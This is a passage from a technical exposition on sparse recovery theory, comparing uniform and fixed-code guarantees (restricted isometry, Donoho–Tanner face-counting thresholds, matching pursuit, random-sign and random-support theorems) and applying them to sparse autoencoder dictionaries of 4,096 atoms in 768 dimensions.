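Two months earlier, in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, Candès and Tao (2004) had proved a weaker result, whose main theorem needs two properties of a random matrix. The "uniform uncertainty principle" is a restricted isometry bound that holds, with high probability, for all small supports at once. The "exact reconstruction principle" provides a certificate for each fixed support and sign pattern, with a separate small chance of failure for each, so the theorem covers only one signal at a time. In the December paper, Candès and Tao proved that the first property, with tighter constants, implies the second. They remarked that "the order of the quantifiers plays a role": the earlier result had left open whether different objects need different matrices.

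Matrices with small constants can be drawn at random. Let A have independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d, so that its atoms have length close to one. For one fixed set of s atoms, the smallest factor by which A shrinks a code on that set falls below 1 − √(s/d) − t with probability at most e^(−dt²/2). A similar bound limits the stretching. There are at most (eN/s)^s sets of s atoms, so a union bound covers all of them once dt²/2 slightly exceeds s·log(eN/s). When s is proportional to k, d of order k log(N/k) is therefore enough for all codes at once.

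The argument is weak at the common size. Uniqueness for k = 40 involves sets of 80 atoms, of which there are about e³⁹¹. The union bound requires d to be about 1,375 to show that, with 99 percent probability, A maps no 80-sparse code to zero. To show that A never shrinks such a code by more than half, it requires d to be about 5,500, which is more than the number of atoms. Uniqueness still holds, because the spark of a Gaussian dictionary already guarantees it.

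The union bound accounts for only part of the slack. For a single set of 80 atoms in 768 dimensions, the approximation that Candès and Tao quote from random matrix theory gives a constant of 0.75. The constant is larger for less typical sets, such as one atom together with the 79 others that overlap it most. In a typical draw, some code of length one on these atoms produces a vector of squared length about 2.3, so δ₈₀ is at least 1.3. Rescaling A can push this below 1 but not below 0.67, because other 80-sparse codes of length one have images with squared length about 0.46. One of the better known sufficient conditions for ℓ1 recovery, as Bastounis and Hansen (2014) report in *On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of compressed sensing*, is δ_{2k} < 4/√41 ≈ 0.62. A typical Gaussian dictionary of this size therefore fails it at k = 40. The condition is not necessary, so ℓ1 minimization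 may still work, and the exact thresholds of Donoho and Tanner are the better tool for deciding that.

Candès and Tao called their constants "overly pessimistic". With half as many rows as columns, their theorem covers codes with up to 0.023 percent of the entries nonzero, which is less than one entry at N = 4096. In their experiments at the same ratio, with fresh random supports and 100 trials per setting, ℓ1 minimization succeeded every time up to about 17 percent. Some of this factor of 700 comes from loose estimates. The rest may be a real difference between the worst code and random ones, because random trials will practically never hit the worst code for a given matrix.

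### What the constants cost

Ayaz and Rauhut wrote their paper largely because of these constants. Their fixed-code theorem for Gaussian matrices guarantees ℓ1 recovery with probability at least 1 − ε if

d ≥ k · [√(2 ln(4N/ε)) + √(2 ln(2/ε)/k) + 1]².

For large N and k this is roughly 2k ln(4N/ε). The proof combines the least-squares certificate h with the small union bound for one fixed code. The length of h is at most √k divided by the smallest singular value of the active columns, which is close to √d − √k for a Gaussian matrix. The inner product of h with an inactive atom therefore has a standard deviation of about √k/(√d − √k). Keeping N such inner products below 1 requires the factor 2 ln(4N/ε).

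They compare this with the uniform condition d ≥ C(k ln(N/k) + ln(2/ε)), where the restricted isometry property gives C of about 200 and a direct analysis of the Gaussian case gives about 12. Their comparison also includes two fixed-code results that are better than their own for real Gaussian matrices. Candès and Recht require slightly more than 2k ln N + k rows, and Chandrasekaran and co-authors require 2k(ln(N/k − 1) + 1).

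| Guarantee for k = 40, N = 4096 | When the code may be chosen | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, by restricted isometry | after the draw | about 38,000 |
| Uniform, direct Gaussian analysis | after the draw | about 2,300 |
| Fixed code, Ayaz and Rauhut | before the draw | about 1,885 |
| Fixed code, Candès and Recht | before the draw | about 1,290 |
| Fixed code, Chandrasekaran and co-authors | before the draw | about 450 |

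The first four rows assume a failure probability of 1 percent. Only the last figure is below 768. It is the value of d at which their bound starts to give a guarantee. At d = 768, Gordon's inequality, on which their method rests, gives a failure probability below one in a billion. So if someone fixes a 40-sparse code and then draws a Gaussian dictionary of the common size, the code is almost certainly the unique ℓ1 minimizer. None of the uniform bounds in the table gives a guarantee at that size.

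The two kinds of proof can also require different equipment. Chun, Li and Adcock (2016), in *Sparsity and Parallel Acquisition*, prove one theorem of each kind for several sensors that record the same object. The fixed-code theorem requires a limit on the largest absolute column sum of the matrices that describe the sensors, and it allows many types of random measurement. The uniform theorem instead requires a limit on the matrices' largest singular value and allows only subgaussian measurements, such as Gaussian ones, but it also covers signals that are sparse in some other orthogonal basis.

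For Gaussian matrices and ℓ1 minimization, the two kinds of guarantee differ only in their constants, since both hold with d of order k log(N/k). In three other settings, the order of growth of d also differs.

### Fourier and Hadamard rows

A Hadamard matrix has entries ±1 and perpendicular rows. Engineers like it for the same reason they like the Fourier matrix, which is that multiplying by it is fast. For a fixed code, a constant multiple of k log N randomly chosen rows suffices. Ayaz and Rauhut credit Candès and Plan with a general theorem of this form for matrices with independent rows and bounded entries.

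A matrix that works for every code needs more rows, or at least all known proofs require more. For Fourier rows, the October paper by Candès and Tao gives a certificate for a fixed support that needs more than k rows by a factor of log N, and a bound for all supports where the factor is (log N)⁶, about 330,000 at N = 4096. *The Restricted Isometry Property of Subsampled Fourier Matrices* (Haviv and Regev, 2015) reduced the uniform requirement to order k log²k log N. Its argument relies on all entries being of similar size, so it also applies to Hadamard matrices.

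Jarosław Błasiok and four co-authors proved in 2019 that part of the excess is unavoidable for Hadamard matrices. Unless the matrix has at least on the order of k log k log(N/k) random rows, it is likely to map some k-sparse vector to zero, and then no algorithm can recover all sparse codes. The result excludes very small k and k close to N. For example, when k = N^(1/2), recovering a fixed code requires fewer rows by a factor of order log N.

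The mechanism is again the comb, but the Hadamard matrix has far more combs. The positions in a Hadamard matrix of size 4096 = 2¹² can be labelled with strings of twelve bits. Any 64 strings that are closed under bitwise addition can be the teeth of a comb, and with a suitable pattern of signs, only 64 of the 4,096 rows have a nonzero inner product with it. The Hadamard matrix has about 1.5 × 10¹³ such sets of 64 rows, whereas the Fourier matrix of the same size has 64. A random choice of 768 rows misses any given set entirely with probability about 1.5 in a million. On average it therefore misses some 22 million sets, and this number varies too little for zero to be realistic.

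Every missed set gives a vector with 64 nonzero entries that A maps to zero. Splitting those entries in half gives two 32-sparse codes for the same y. At the common size, uniqueness for all 40-sparse codes therefore fails for practically every draw of Hadamard rows. This repeats the toy example of n dictionaries and n codes with actual matrices. Any comb fixed in advance is unlikely to cause a failure, but there are so many combs that at least one almost certainly does. The experiments of Candès and colleagues with Fourier rows suggest that a 40-sparse code chosen beforehand is still probably unique.

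Bastounis and Hansen use a "flip test" to show that the uniform guarantee fails in imaging practice. They reconstruct the wavelet coefficients of an image from subsampled Fourier or Hadamard data. Then they reverse the order of the coefficients, measure and reconstruct again, and undo the reversal. The reversal doesn't change the sparsity, so a uniform guarantee would give both reconstructions the same error bound. In their examples the original is reconstructed well and the flipped version badly, in one case even with 97 percent of all possible measurements. This happens because the sampling patterns suit the way real images distribute their coefficients over coarse and fine scales, and flipping changes that distribution. A single bad reconstruction can refute a useful uniform bound, whereas confirming the restricted isometry property for a given matrix is NP-hard in general.

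### Greedy selection

At each step, orthogonal matching pursuit picks the atom whose inner product with the residual of y is largest. In 2007 Joel Tropp and Anna Gilbert proved that, for a k-sparse code fixed before the matrix is drawn, k steps of this method recover the code with high probability from order k log N Gaussian measurements. The inactive atoms are independent of y, and also of the residual as long as the method has chosen only correct atoms, so none of them is likely to have a large inner product with it.

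Someone who chooses the code after the draw can destroy this independence. In a Gaussian dictionary of the common size, they can pick any atom as a decoy and give the code the value 1 on the forty atoms with the largest inner products with the decoy. These inner products average about 0.097, so the decoy's inner product with y is about 3.9. The forty correct atoms' inner products with y average about 1.4, and the largest is around 1.9. The method therefore picks the decoy first, so after forty steps it has at most 39 of the correct atoms and cannot have recovered the code. The one-shot rule that stood in for an SAE encoder also picks the decoy. If the forty atoms were chosen without looking at the dictionary, the largest inner product with y would typically be at most 0.85 among the wrong atoms and near 1.5 among the correct ones.

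This construction works whenever k times a typical large inner product, which is of order √(log(N/k)/d), exceeds a constant. Ignoring logarithms, this happens once k is somewhat above √d. Holger Rauhut's 2008 paper *On the impossibility of uniform sparse reconstruction using greedy methods* gives the general result that k steps of matching pursuit on a random matrix cannot recover all k-sparse codes unless d grows roughly like k². The square-root limit from coherence is therefore a real limit for this algorithm, although it was an artefact of the proof for ℓ1 minimization.

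Extra steps let the method recover from picking a wrong atom. Once it has also picked all the correct ones, refitting gives the wrong atom the value zero, as long as the chosen atoms are independent. Tong Zhang showed in 2011 that, under a restricted isometry condition at sparsity 31k, 30k steps are enough for every k-sparse code, which brings the required d back to order k log N. At k = 40, this condition concerns sets of 1,240 atoms, which are always dependent in 768 dimensions, so the theorem cannot apply at the common size.

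### Codes that are only approximately sparse

The gap that Morgan and Nelson cite for approximately sparse vectors goes back to a 2009 paper by Albert Cohen, Wolfgang Dahmen and Ronald DeVore. Let x_k be the code that keeps only the k largest entries of x, and let e = x − x_k be the tail. In their terms, a recovery method has *instance optimality* in ℓ2 if its error is at most C‖e‖ for some constant C.

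A short argument shows why no method can have this property for all x unless d grows in proportion to N. Let h be any vector with Ah = 0, and let hᵢ be one of its entries. The code with the single entry −hᵢ at position i is sparse, so the method must return it exactly from its measurements. The vector z that agrees with h except for a zero at position i has the same measurements, because the two differ by h. So the method returns the one-entry code for z too, and its error is exactly ‖h‖. Instance optimality then demands ‖h‖ ≤ C‖z‖, which means that no single entry may dominate a vector that A maps to zero. But such vectors form a space of dimension at least N − d. Project each of the N coordinate directions onto this space. The squared lengths of the projections add up to at least N − d, so one of them is at least 1 − d/N. For that projection ‖z‖² is at most (d/N)‖h‖², and it follows that

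d ≥ N/C².

For a vector fixed before A is drawn, the noisy bound proves that order k log(N/k) Gaussian measurements suffice, at least for the impractical method that searches all k-sparse codes for the best fit to y. Since y = Ax_k + Ae, x_k fits the measurements to within ‖Ae‖, and the best k-sparse code fits at least as well. The two codes therefore differ by at most 2‖Ae‖/√(1 − δ_{2k}). Because e was fixed before the draw, ‖Ae‖ is close to ‖e‖ with high probability, so the total error is at most a constant times ‖e‖. The restricted isometry part of this argument holds for all codes together. Only the estimate of ‖Ae‖ requires e to be fixed first, because someone who knows A can choose a tail that A stretches by a factor of about 1 + √(N/d).

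A uniform guarantee is still possible if one measures the tail by the sum of its absolute values. Bastounis and Hansen quote a theorem that, when δ_{2k} < 0.62, bounds the error of ℓ1 minimization for every x by a constant times this sum divided by √k. For k = 40 and a tail spread evenly over the other 4,056 positions, the sum divided by √k is about ten times ‖e‖.

The impossibility result matters more for wider dictionaries. With d = 768 and N = 4096, it implies only that C is at least 2.3, which would be tolerable. For the SAEs with 65,536 atoms on the same model, C is at least 9.2.

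## A random dictionary with most or all supports and signs: the Donoho–Tanner thresholds

For 40-sparse codes over 4,096 Gaussian atoms, the best bounds in the previous section require about 2,300 dimensions for a uniform guarantee and about 450 for a code fixed in advance. Both figures come from inequalities, so the gap between them may be partly an artefact of the proofs. David Donoho and Jared Tanner replaced the inequalities with a far more precise method, counting the faces of a polytope. By their count, a typical Gaussian dictionary with only 768 dimensions recovers all 40-sparse codes, though with a small margin.

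### Codes as faces

The codes whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form an N-dimensional solid called the *cross-polytope*. For N = 2 it is a square standing on one corner, and for N = 3 it is an octahedron. Its corners are the 2N codes with a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Choosing k positions and a sign for each selects k corners, which span a face of dimension k − 1. The interior of this face consists of all codes with that support and those signs whose absolute values sum to 1. Each combination of support and signs therefore corresponds to one face, and each support of size k gives 2^k faces.

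Multiplication by A flattens the cross-polytope into a polytope P in d dimensions, whose corners are among the atoms and their negatives. A vector y lies in P exactly when it has a code whose absolute values sum to at most 1. For a code x on a face F, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, there are two cases.

- If Ax lies in the interior of P, a slightly longer multiple of Ax still lies in P. Scaling back gives a code for Ax with a sum below 1, so ℓ1 minimization doesn't return x.
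- If the image of F is again a face of P, with the same k corners and no other atoms on it, then no code for Ax has a smaller sum, and x is the only code with sum 1.

In *High-Dimensional Centrally Symmetric Polytopes with Neighborliness Proportional to Dimension*, Donoho (2006) calls the first kind of face "swallowed up" and says the second survives the projection. The dual certificate h from the first section shows that a face F survives, because the plane of all v with ⟨h, v⟩ = 1 touches P along the image of F and the rest of P lies strictly to one side.

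In the four-atom dictionary, the cross-polytope has 24 edges, one for each choice of two atoms and their signs. P is a polyhedron with eight corners and triangular faces, so by Euler's formula it has 18 edges. Six of the cross-polytope's edges are therefore missing from P, and ℓ1 minimization recovers 75 percent of the support-and-sign patterns with two active atoms. The missing edges are those for a₁ and a₂ with equal signs, and for a₄ with either a₁ or a₂ with opposite signs. The other three supports of size two lose no edges. ℓ1 minimization recovers every pattern with one active atom, because all eight corners of the cross-polytope remain corners of P.

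For non-negative codes, the kind most SAEs produce, the *simplex* takes the place of the cross-polytope. It contains the codes with non-negative entries that sum to 1, so it has one face per support. In the four-atom dictionary, its image is a tetrahedron, and all six edges of the simplex remain edges of the image. The corresponding procedure picks the non-negative code for y with the smallest sum. Minimizing the sum is still necessary at realistic sizes. When the number of Gaussian atoms is well over twice the number of dimensions, some combination of all the atoms with positive coefficients almost certainly equals zero. Adding positive multiples of those coefficients to a code gives infinitely many other non-negative codes for the same vector.

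### Three thresholds

How large k can be depends on how many faces have to survive. Stojnic (2009), in *Various thresholds for ℓ1-optimization in compressed sensing*, defines three limits, following Donoho, for a random matrix and large dimensions:

- The *weak threshold* is the largest k for which ℓ1 minimization succeeds with high probability when both the support and the signs are fixed before the draw of the matrix.
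- The *sectional threshold* fixes only the support, and one matrix must work for all sign patterns on it.
- The *strong threshold* fixes nothing, and one matrix must work for all supports and all signs, even if an opponent picks the code after seeing the matrix.

The values of the nonzero entries are arbitrary in all three. Non-negative codes have only one possible sign pattern on a given support, so their sectional and weak thresholds are equal.

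To locate the thresholds, Donoho starts from an exact formula by Affentranger and Schneider for the expected number of faces that a random projection swallows. For faces of dimension k − 1 it reads

expected number lost = 2 · Σ β(F, G) · γ(G, C),

where C is the cross-polytope and the sum runs over all such faces F and all larger faces G that contain F and have dimension d + 1, d + 3, and so on. The internal angle β(F, G) is the fraction of directions within the span of G that lead from F into G. The external angle γ(G, C) is the fraction of directions perpendicular to G in which a plane can touch C along G. As N grows, the number of pairs (F, G) increases exponentially and the angles shrink exponentially, so each threshold is the point where one exponential rate overtakes another.

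The three limits differ only in the number we compare with the expected loss. If the loss is far below 1, a typical matrix preserves every face, which is the strong guarantee. If it is far below the number of supports, a typical matrix preserves all sign patterns on most supports. If it is far below the number of support-and-sign patterns, a typical matrix preserves most of those patterns.

Only the weak threshold is certain to be exact. Above the strong limit, the expected number of lost faces grows exponentially, but a few rare matrices that lose huge numbers of faces could produce that average. Donoho therefore calls his strong and sectional limits lower bounds. Donoho and Tanner later treat the strong limit as an exact transition, whereas Stojnic (2013), in *Lifting ℓ1-optimization strong and sectional thresholds*, still lists the exact strong and sectional values as open questions. This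 disagreement doesn't affect the guarantees here, which need only lower bounds.

### The values at one half and for small ratios

When A has half as many rows as columns, Donoho and Tanner give the weak threshold as k = 0.3848d and the strong one as k = 0.0894d. For non-negative codes the values rise to 0.5581d and 0.1335d. (The equation for the weak threshold given further below yields 0.3857 instead of 0.3848, a difference too small to matter here.)

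These values largely explain the factor of 700 between theorem and experiment in Candès and Tao's work. The strong and weak thresholds are 4.5 and 19.2 percent of N, whereas their theorem covered only 0.023 percent. So a factor of about 190 came from loose estimates, and the real difference between all codes and typical codes is at most a factor of about 4.

The weak threshold can exceed d/2, above which some codes are not unique, by the spark theorem. According to Donoho, this happens once d exceeds about 0.70N, and the weak threshold approaches d as d approaches N. The strong threshold never exceeds 0.17d. There are always sets of more than d/2 atoms for which ℓ1 recovery fails, but below the weak threshold they are rare. Donoho also cites McMullen and Shephard's bound on the uniform guarantee, which limits k to (d + 1)/3 for every dictionary with many atoms, random or designed. For d =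 768, the limit is 256.

When d is small compared with N, the thresholds approach simple formulas:

- weak, for signed and non-negative codes alike: k ≈ d / (2 ln(N/d));
- strong, signed: k ≈ d / (2e · ln(N/(d√π)));
- strong, non-negative: k ≈ d / (2e · ln(N/(2d√π))).

To leading order, requiring success on every pattern instead of nearly every pattern reduces the allowed number of nonzeros by a factor of e ≈ 2.72. The reduction factor for a uniform guarantee, as computed by counting faces, therefore stays bounded however large the dictionary becomes.

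The strong formulas are useless at the common size, where N/d is only 5.3, because they give 128 for signed codes and 346 for non-negative codes, several times the correct limits. Donoho and Tanner warn that the formulas approach the true thresholds slowly and from above. *Exponential Bounds Implying Construction of Compressed Sensing Matrices* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) gives a safer version with a constant added to the denominator. For signed codes, this version is k = d/(2e · ln(N/d) + 10), which gives 40 at the common size and is below the true limit for all practical ratios, according to numerical checks.

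### A fixed code and a random code have the same chance

"Fix one code, then draw the matrix" and "draw the support and signs at random as well" sound like different experiments. For a Gaussian matrix they have the same success probability. Reordering the atoms or reversing the signs of some of them turns one Gaussian matrix into another that is equally likely. Any pattern of k positions and signs can be turned into any other in this way, so every pattern has the same probability p of success. If there are M patterns, the expected share of surviving faces is

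(1/M) · (p + p + … + p) = p.

The share of surviving faces, averaged over matrices, is thus exactly the "for each" probability for one code. The second bridge in the first section gave only an inequality between the two kinds of guarantee, because it allowed some codes to be harder than others. Here symmetry makes all codes equally hard before the matrix is drawn, though some patterns succeed and others fail afterward. The argument doesn't need the Gaussian distribution, only that the order and signs of the atoms are completely random.

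This equality connects face counting with a second line of research, which studies one fixed code directly. Moving a code x slightly in certain directions does not increase the sum of its entries' absolute values, and these directions form a cone. ℓ1 minimization recovers x if and only if no nonzero vector u with Au = 0 lies in that cone. For a Gaussian matrix, the vectors with Au = 0 form a random subspace of dimension N − d, so the probability of recovering x is the probability that this subspace meets the cone only at zero.

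In 2012 Venkat Chandrasekaran, Benjamin Recht, Pablo Parrilo and Alan Willsky answered half of this question with an inequality of Gordon's, which guarantees that the subspace misses the cone once d exceeds a measure of the cone's width. The figure of 450 rows for k = 40 comes from this result. Stojnic had already used the same inequality for all three thresholds by changing the set that the subspace has to miss. For the weak threshold, this set contains the directions that make recovery fail for one fixed pattern, and for the strong threshold it contains every direction that does so for at least one pattern.

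Dennis Amelunxen, Martin Lotz, Michael McCoy and Joel Tropp proved both halves in 2014. They measure a cone by its *statistical dimension*, the average squared length of the projection of a standard Gaussian vector onto it. For a subspace, this is the ordinary dimension. If the statistical dimension is well below d, a random subspace of dimension N − d very probably meets the cone only at the origin. If it is well above d, the subspace very probably meets the cone elsewhere too. The width of the transition is of order √N.

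For a code with k nonzero entries, the statistical dimension is very nearly

min over τ ≥ 0 of k(1 + τ²) + 2(N − k)·[(1 + τ²)Φ(−τ) − τφ(τ)],

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. Each active position contributes 1 + τ². Each inactive position contributes the average squared amount by which the absolute value of a standard normal variable exceeds τ, counting zero when it doesn't. Non-negative codes need only the excess on one side, so the factor 2 disappears. Setting the expression equal to d gives the weak threshold, and Stojnic derives an equivalent equation.

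At N = 4096 and k = 40, the minimum is about 246, at τ ≈ 1.95, so a fixed 40-sparse code needs roughly that many rows rather than 450, or about 210 if it is non-negative. With 768 rows, the theorem of Amelunxen and co-authors bounds the failure probability by about one in a thousand. Because of the symmetry, any bound on the expected share of lost faces also bounds this probability, and the finite-size bound in Donoho and Tanner's 2008 paper puts it below 10⁻²⁹.

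### The thresholds at the common size

Solving the equations at d/N = 0.1875 gives the following limits on k. The weak limits come from the formula above, and the others come from numerically solving the conditions that define Donoho's lower bounds and the corresponding conditions for the simplex.

| Threshold | Fixed before the draw | One matrix must work for | Signed codes | Non-negative codes |
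|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | support and signs | all values | about 182 | about 242 |
| Sectional | support | all signs and values | about 99 | about 242 |
| Strong | nothing | all supports, signs and values | about 45 | about 58 |

The common sparsity of 40 is below all of them. But the limits describe very large matrices, and 40 is close to 45, so the strong entry needs a check at finite size. In their 2008 paper, Donoho and Tanner bound the expected number of lost faces of the cross-polytope by

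0.16 · N²(N + 2)³ · e^(−dθ/2),

where θ is the relative distance of k below the strong limit. The proof is rigorous except for the constant 1/2 in the exponent, which they established by numerical evaluation. At k = 40 the distance θ is about 0.12, and the bound comes to about 0.003. The probability that a matrix loses at least one face cannot exceed the expected number of lost faces. So more than 99 percent of Gaussian dictionaries of this size make every 40-sparse code the unique ℓ1 minimizer for its vector and, by the argument in the first section, the only code for that vector with so few nonzero entries.

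The margin is narrow, since at k = 41 the same bound is about 16 and guarantees nothing, although the exact exponent would give a somewhat better bound. Donoho and Tanner's figures for a similar size agree with this. With 5,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, at least half of all random matrices recover every code up to k = 56, and a typical matrix recovers all but one in 10¹⁵ patterns up to k = 117. With 500 dimensions, the two figures drop to 21 and 23. They are close because the finite-size bound for typical patterns is weak for such small matrices; the large-dimension limit would be about 95.

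Adding atoms removes the uniform guarantee. With 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the next SAE width that Karvonen and colleagues trained, the strong limit drops to about 31 for signed codes and about 37 for non-negative codes, both below 40. The weak limit for signed codes is still about 116.

For a Gaussian dictionary with 4,096 atoms, the strong guarantee covers only two of the sparsities that Karvonen and colleagues targeted, 20 and 40. At 80 and 160, ℓ1 minimization would still recover almost every code, but the theorems no longer rule out exceptions. At 320 it would fail on most codes, because a code with that many active atoms needs about 1,140 dimensions, or 920 if it is non-negative. The sparsest code would still be unique, because the spark theorem covers k up to 384. At 640, the spark theorem no longer guarantees uniqueness either.

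### How far the thresholds depend on Gaussian matrices

The proofs assume Gaussian entries or a uniformly random projection, but Donoho and Tanner suspected early on that the thresholds hold more widely. In their 2008 paper, they tested an 85 × 100 matrix of random signs. Their theory predicts that, for most Gaussian matrices of this size, ℓ1 minimization recovers every code with seven nonzero entries. With the random-sign matrix, it recovered all 100,000 random patterns they tried. This agrees with the prediction but is only a weak test of the uniform claim, because there are about two trillion patterns with seven nonzero entries.

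The main evidence is in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009). Donoho and Tanner solved millions of linear programs with random matrices of several families and sizes, and recorded where recovery changes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing. In one experiment they observed random Fourier coefficients of signals with 200 entries, varied the number of coefficients and the number of nonzero entries, and counted a reconstruction as correct if it was accurate to six digits. The line where half of the reconstructions succeed lies close to the weak threshold for Gaussian matrices. They found the same boundary when fitting regressions to data with a few large outliers, using random columns of a Hadamard matrix as the design. Earlier simulations by Donoho and Stodden showed that even forward stepwise regression, a greedy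 method that adds one variable at a time, starts to fail abruptly near this boundary.

The boundary looks the same across families of matrices, but a statistical analysis found differences that shrink as the matrices grow. Donoho and Tanner reject the hypothesis that the success rates are identical at finite sizes, and conclude that the data are consistent with the same threshold in the limit of large matrices.

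Experiments with random patterns can only reveal the weak threshold, and the strong threshold is not universal. At the common size, the combs of the previous section rule out uniqueness for some 32-sparse codes under nearly every random choice of Hadamard rows, while more than 99 percent of Gaussian matrices recover every code up to k = 40. The two kinds of matrix can give the same result on nearly all patterns and still differ in whether exceptions exist.

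These results are even harder to extend to a trained SAE decoder, because every family in the experiments was random and unrelated to the codes. Training adjusts the atoms to the activations, and the experiments do not show which learned dictionaries would behave like random ones. Suppose that a Gaussian dictionary of the common size has a single defect of the kind that SAEs may have, with one atom an exact copy of another. Any code that uses either atom can then shift weight to the other, or cancel weight between them, without increasing the sum of absolute values, so ℓ1 minimization fails on every pattern that includes either one. For random patterns with 40 active atoms, this raises the failure rate from below 10⁻²⁹ to 1.9 percent, which would still put the dictionary on the successful side of the boundary in a plot of success rates. The strong guarantee, however, is lost already at k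 = 1.

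## A fixed dictionary with random supports, signs or values

The thresholds in the previous section apply to random dictionaries. Other theorems fix the dictionary and make the code random, which gives guarantees that hold for most codes. The guarantee depends heavily on whether the support, the signs or the values are random.

### Sixty-four spikes and sixty-four sinusoids

A small dictionary with a well-known ambiguity shows the difference. It has 64 dimensions and 128 atoms. Half of the atoms are spikes, the coordinate directions e₁, …, e₆₄. The others are complex sinusoids f₁, …, f₆₄, where f_j has the entry e^(2πijt/64)/8 at position t. The spikes are perpendicular to each other, and so are the sinusoids. A spike and a sinusoid always have an inner product of absolute value 1/8, which is therefore the coherence. As Tropp (2007), in *On the Linear Independence of Spikes and Sines*, recalls,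 evenly spaced spikes, like the comb in the section on random matrices, add up to evenly spaced sinusoids whenever the dimension is a square number. In 64 dimensions,

e₈ + e₁₆ + … + e₆₄ = f₈ + f₁₆ + … + f₆₄.

At every eighth position, each of the eight sinusoids equals 1/8, so they add up to 1. At all other positions they cancel. The vector y on either side of the equation has two codes, each with eight nonzero entries whose absolute values sum to 8. So neither code is the unique sparsest one or the unique ℓ1 minimizer.

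David Donoho and Philip Stark proved in 1989 that p spikes and q sinusoids are linearly independent if pq < 64. Any 15 atoms satisfy this, but some sets of 16 are dependent, so the spark is 16 and uniqueness is guaranteed for every code only up to k = 7. Of the 9.3 × 10¹⁹ sets of 16 atoms, only 64 are dependent, and each consists of eight evenly spaced spikes and eight evenly spaced sinusoids. A code with k = 8 can fail to be unique only if its support lies inside one of these sets, and about one in 1.7 million supports of size eight does.

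In the following table, we start from the code with eight equal, evenly spaced spikes and randomize one part of it at a time. Signs are restricted to plus and minus.

| Random part | What stays fixed | Only code with at most eight atoms? | Only ℓ1 minimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the spikes | equal positive values | yes, except for 8 of 4.4 billion choices | yes, with the same 8 exceptions |
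| Signs | even spacing, equal magnitudes | yes, for 252 of 256 patterns | yes, for the same 252 |
| Values | even spacing, all signs plus | yes, with probability 1 | never |

The four bad sign patterns are the two with all signs equal and the two with alternating signs, because a sinusoid in the dictionary matches each of them at all eight spikes. The last row shows how the two kinds of uniqueness differ. If the eight values are positive but unequal, no other code with eight atoms gives the same y. But subtracting a small amount t from each spike and adding t to each of the eight sinusoids changes neither y nor the sum of absolute values, so the ℓ1 minimizer is not unique. Randomizing the values can't help ℓ1 minimization, because its success depends only on the support and signs.

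### What random signs gain

The success of ℓ1 minimization depends on the dual certificate, the vector h from the first section. Let A_S be the matrix of the atoms in the support S, and let σ be the vector of their coefficients' signs in the sparse decomposition. For an atom a_j outside S, let w_j = A_S⁺a_j be the coefficients of its least-squares approximation by atoms in S, where A_S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A_S. The least-squares candidate for h has inner product ⟨w_j, σ⟩ with a_j. It is a valid certificate if the atoms in S are linearly independent and |⟨w_j, σ⟩| < 1 for every atom a_j outside S.

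An opponent who picks the signs will match them to the entries of w_j, so that all the terms add up. The inner product is then the sum of the absolute values of these entries, the ℓ1 norm of w_j. For the least-squares h to work with every sign pattern on S, this norm must be below 1 for every outside atom. With independent fair signs, most of the terms cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum with random signs strays from zero, gives

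P(|⟨w_j, σ⟩| ≥ 1) ≤ 2·exp(−1/(2‖w_j‖²)),

where ‖w_j‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norm can be √k times as large as the ℓ2 norm. Suppose that forty active atoms are perpendicular and an outside atom has inner product 1/40 with each of them. The ℓ1 norm of w_j is exactly 1, so h fails when all signs are plus. The ℓ2 norm is only 0.158, and with random signs this atom causes a failure with probability at most 4 × 10⁻⁹.

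Summed over all 4,056 outside atoms, the bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 1 percent if every w_j has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.19. In a typical Gaussian dictionary of the common size, the ℓ2 norm is about 0.23 and the ℓ1 norm about 1.2. The condition for all signs therefore fails for most outside atoms, but the least-squares h still works for roughly 92 percent of random sign patterns. ℓ1 minimization succeeds far more often, since another h can work when the least-squares one fails.

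Tropp (2008), in *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries*, turns the argument into a theorem for any fixed dictionary. The support S and the magnitudes may be arbitrary, as long as A_S shrinks no vector by more than a factor of √2. Each inner product between a_j and an atom in S is at most μ in absolute value, which limits ‖w_j‖ to 2μ√k. The probability that ℓ1 minimization fails is then at most

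2N·exp(−1/(8μ²k)).

For a dictionary close to the Welch bound, this allows k of order d/log N, instead of the √d that coherence guarantees for all codes. At the common size, the constants outweigh this gain. Even if the dictionary reached the Welch bound, a failure rate of 1 percent would require k ≤ 8, whereas the coherence condition covers every code up to k = 15. With the same ratio of atoms to dimensions, the theorem about random signs allows a larger k than the coherence condition only above about 3,000 dimensions.

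### What random supports gain

The theorem about signs assumes that the atoms in S are well conditioned, meaning that they behave roughly like perpendicular vectors. A common measure of this is the norm of A_SᵀA_S − I, which is zero for perpendicular atoms and at least 1 for dependent ones. For arbitrary supports, the norm is at most (k − 1)μ, where μ is the coherence. Tropp's main result is that for most supports it grows like √k·μ, up to a logarithmic factor.

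The improvement comes from averaging over supports. The *operator norm* ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a code. The squared inner products of one atom with all the others sum to less than ‖A‖², and a random support of size k contains about k/N of this total. Tight frames attain the smallest possible value of ‖A‖², which is N/d, so for them the sum over the support is at most about k/d. A few large inner products can still make the sum large for particular supports, so the theorems also require low coherence.

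Tropp proves, for uniformly random supports of size k ≥ 4 and any s ≥ 1, that if

12·√(μ²k·ln(k/2 + 1)·s) + (2k/N)‖A‖² ≤ 0.78·δ,

then the norm of A_SᵀA_S − I is at least δ with probability at most (k/2)^(−s). With δ = 1/2 and s = 1, the right side is 0.39. At the common size with k = 40, the left side is 4.4 even for a tight frame at the Welch bound. To satisfy the condition at the same ratio of atoms to dimensions, such a frame would need about 94,000 dimensions, and the theorem would then cover 95 percent of supports. The older bound (k − 1)μ covers *every* support from about 4,900 dimensions. For tight frames of this kind, the random-support theorem overtakes it only at around k = 1,600. Tropp acknowledges that the dimension must be quite large before the new result is quantitatively better.

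*Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015) later improved the rate. It gives conditions, based on the coherence and the mean squared inner product, under which most sets of k columns are well conditioned. For many explicitly constructed families of matrices, a number of rows proportional to k is enough to meet these conditions, without a logarithmic factor.

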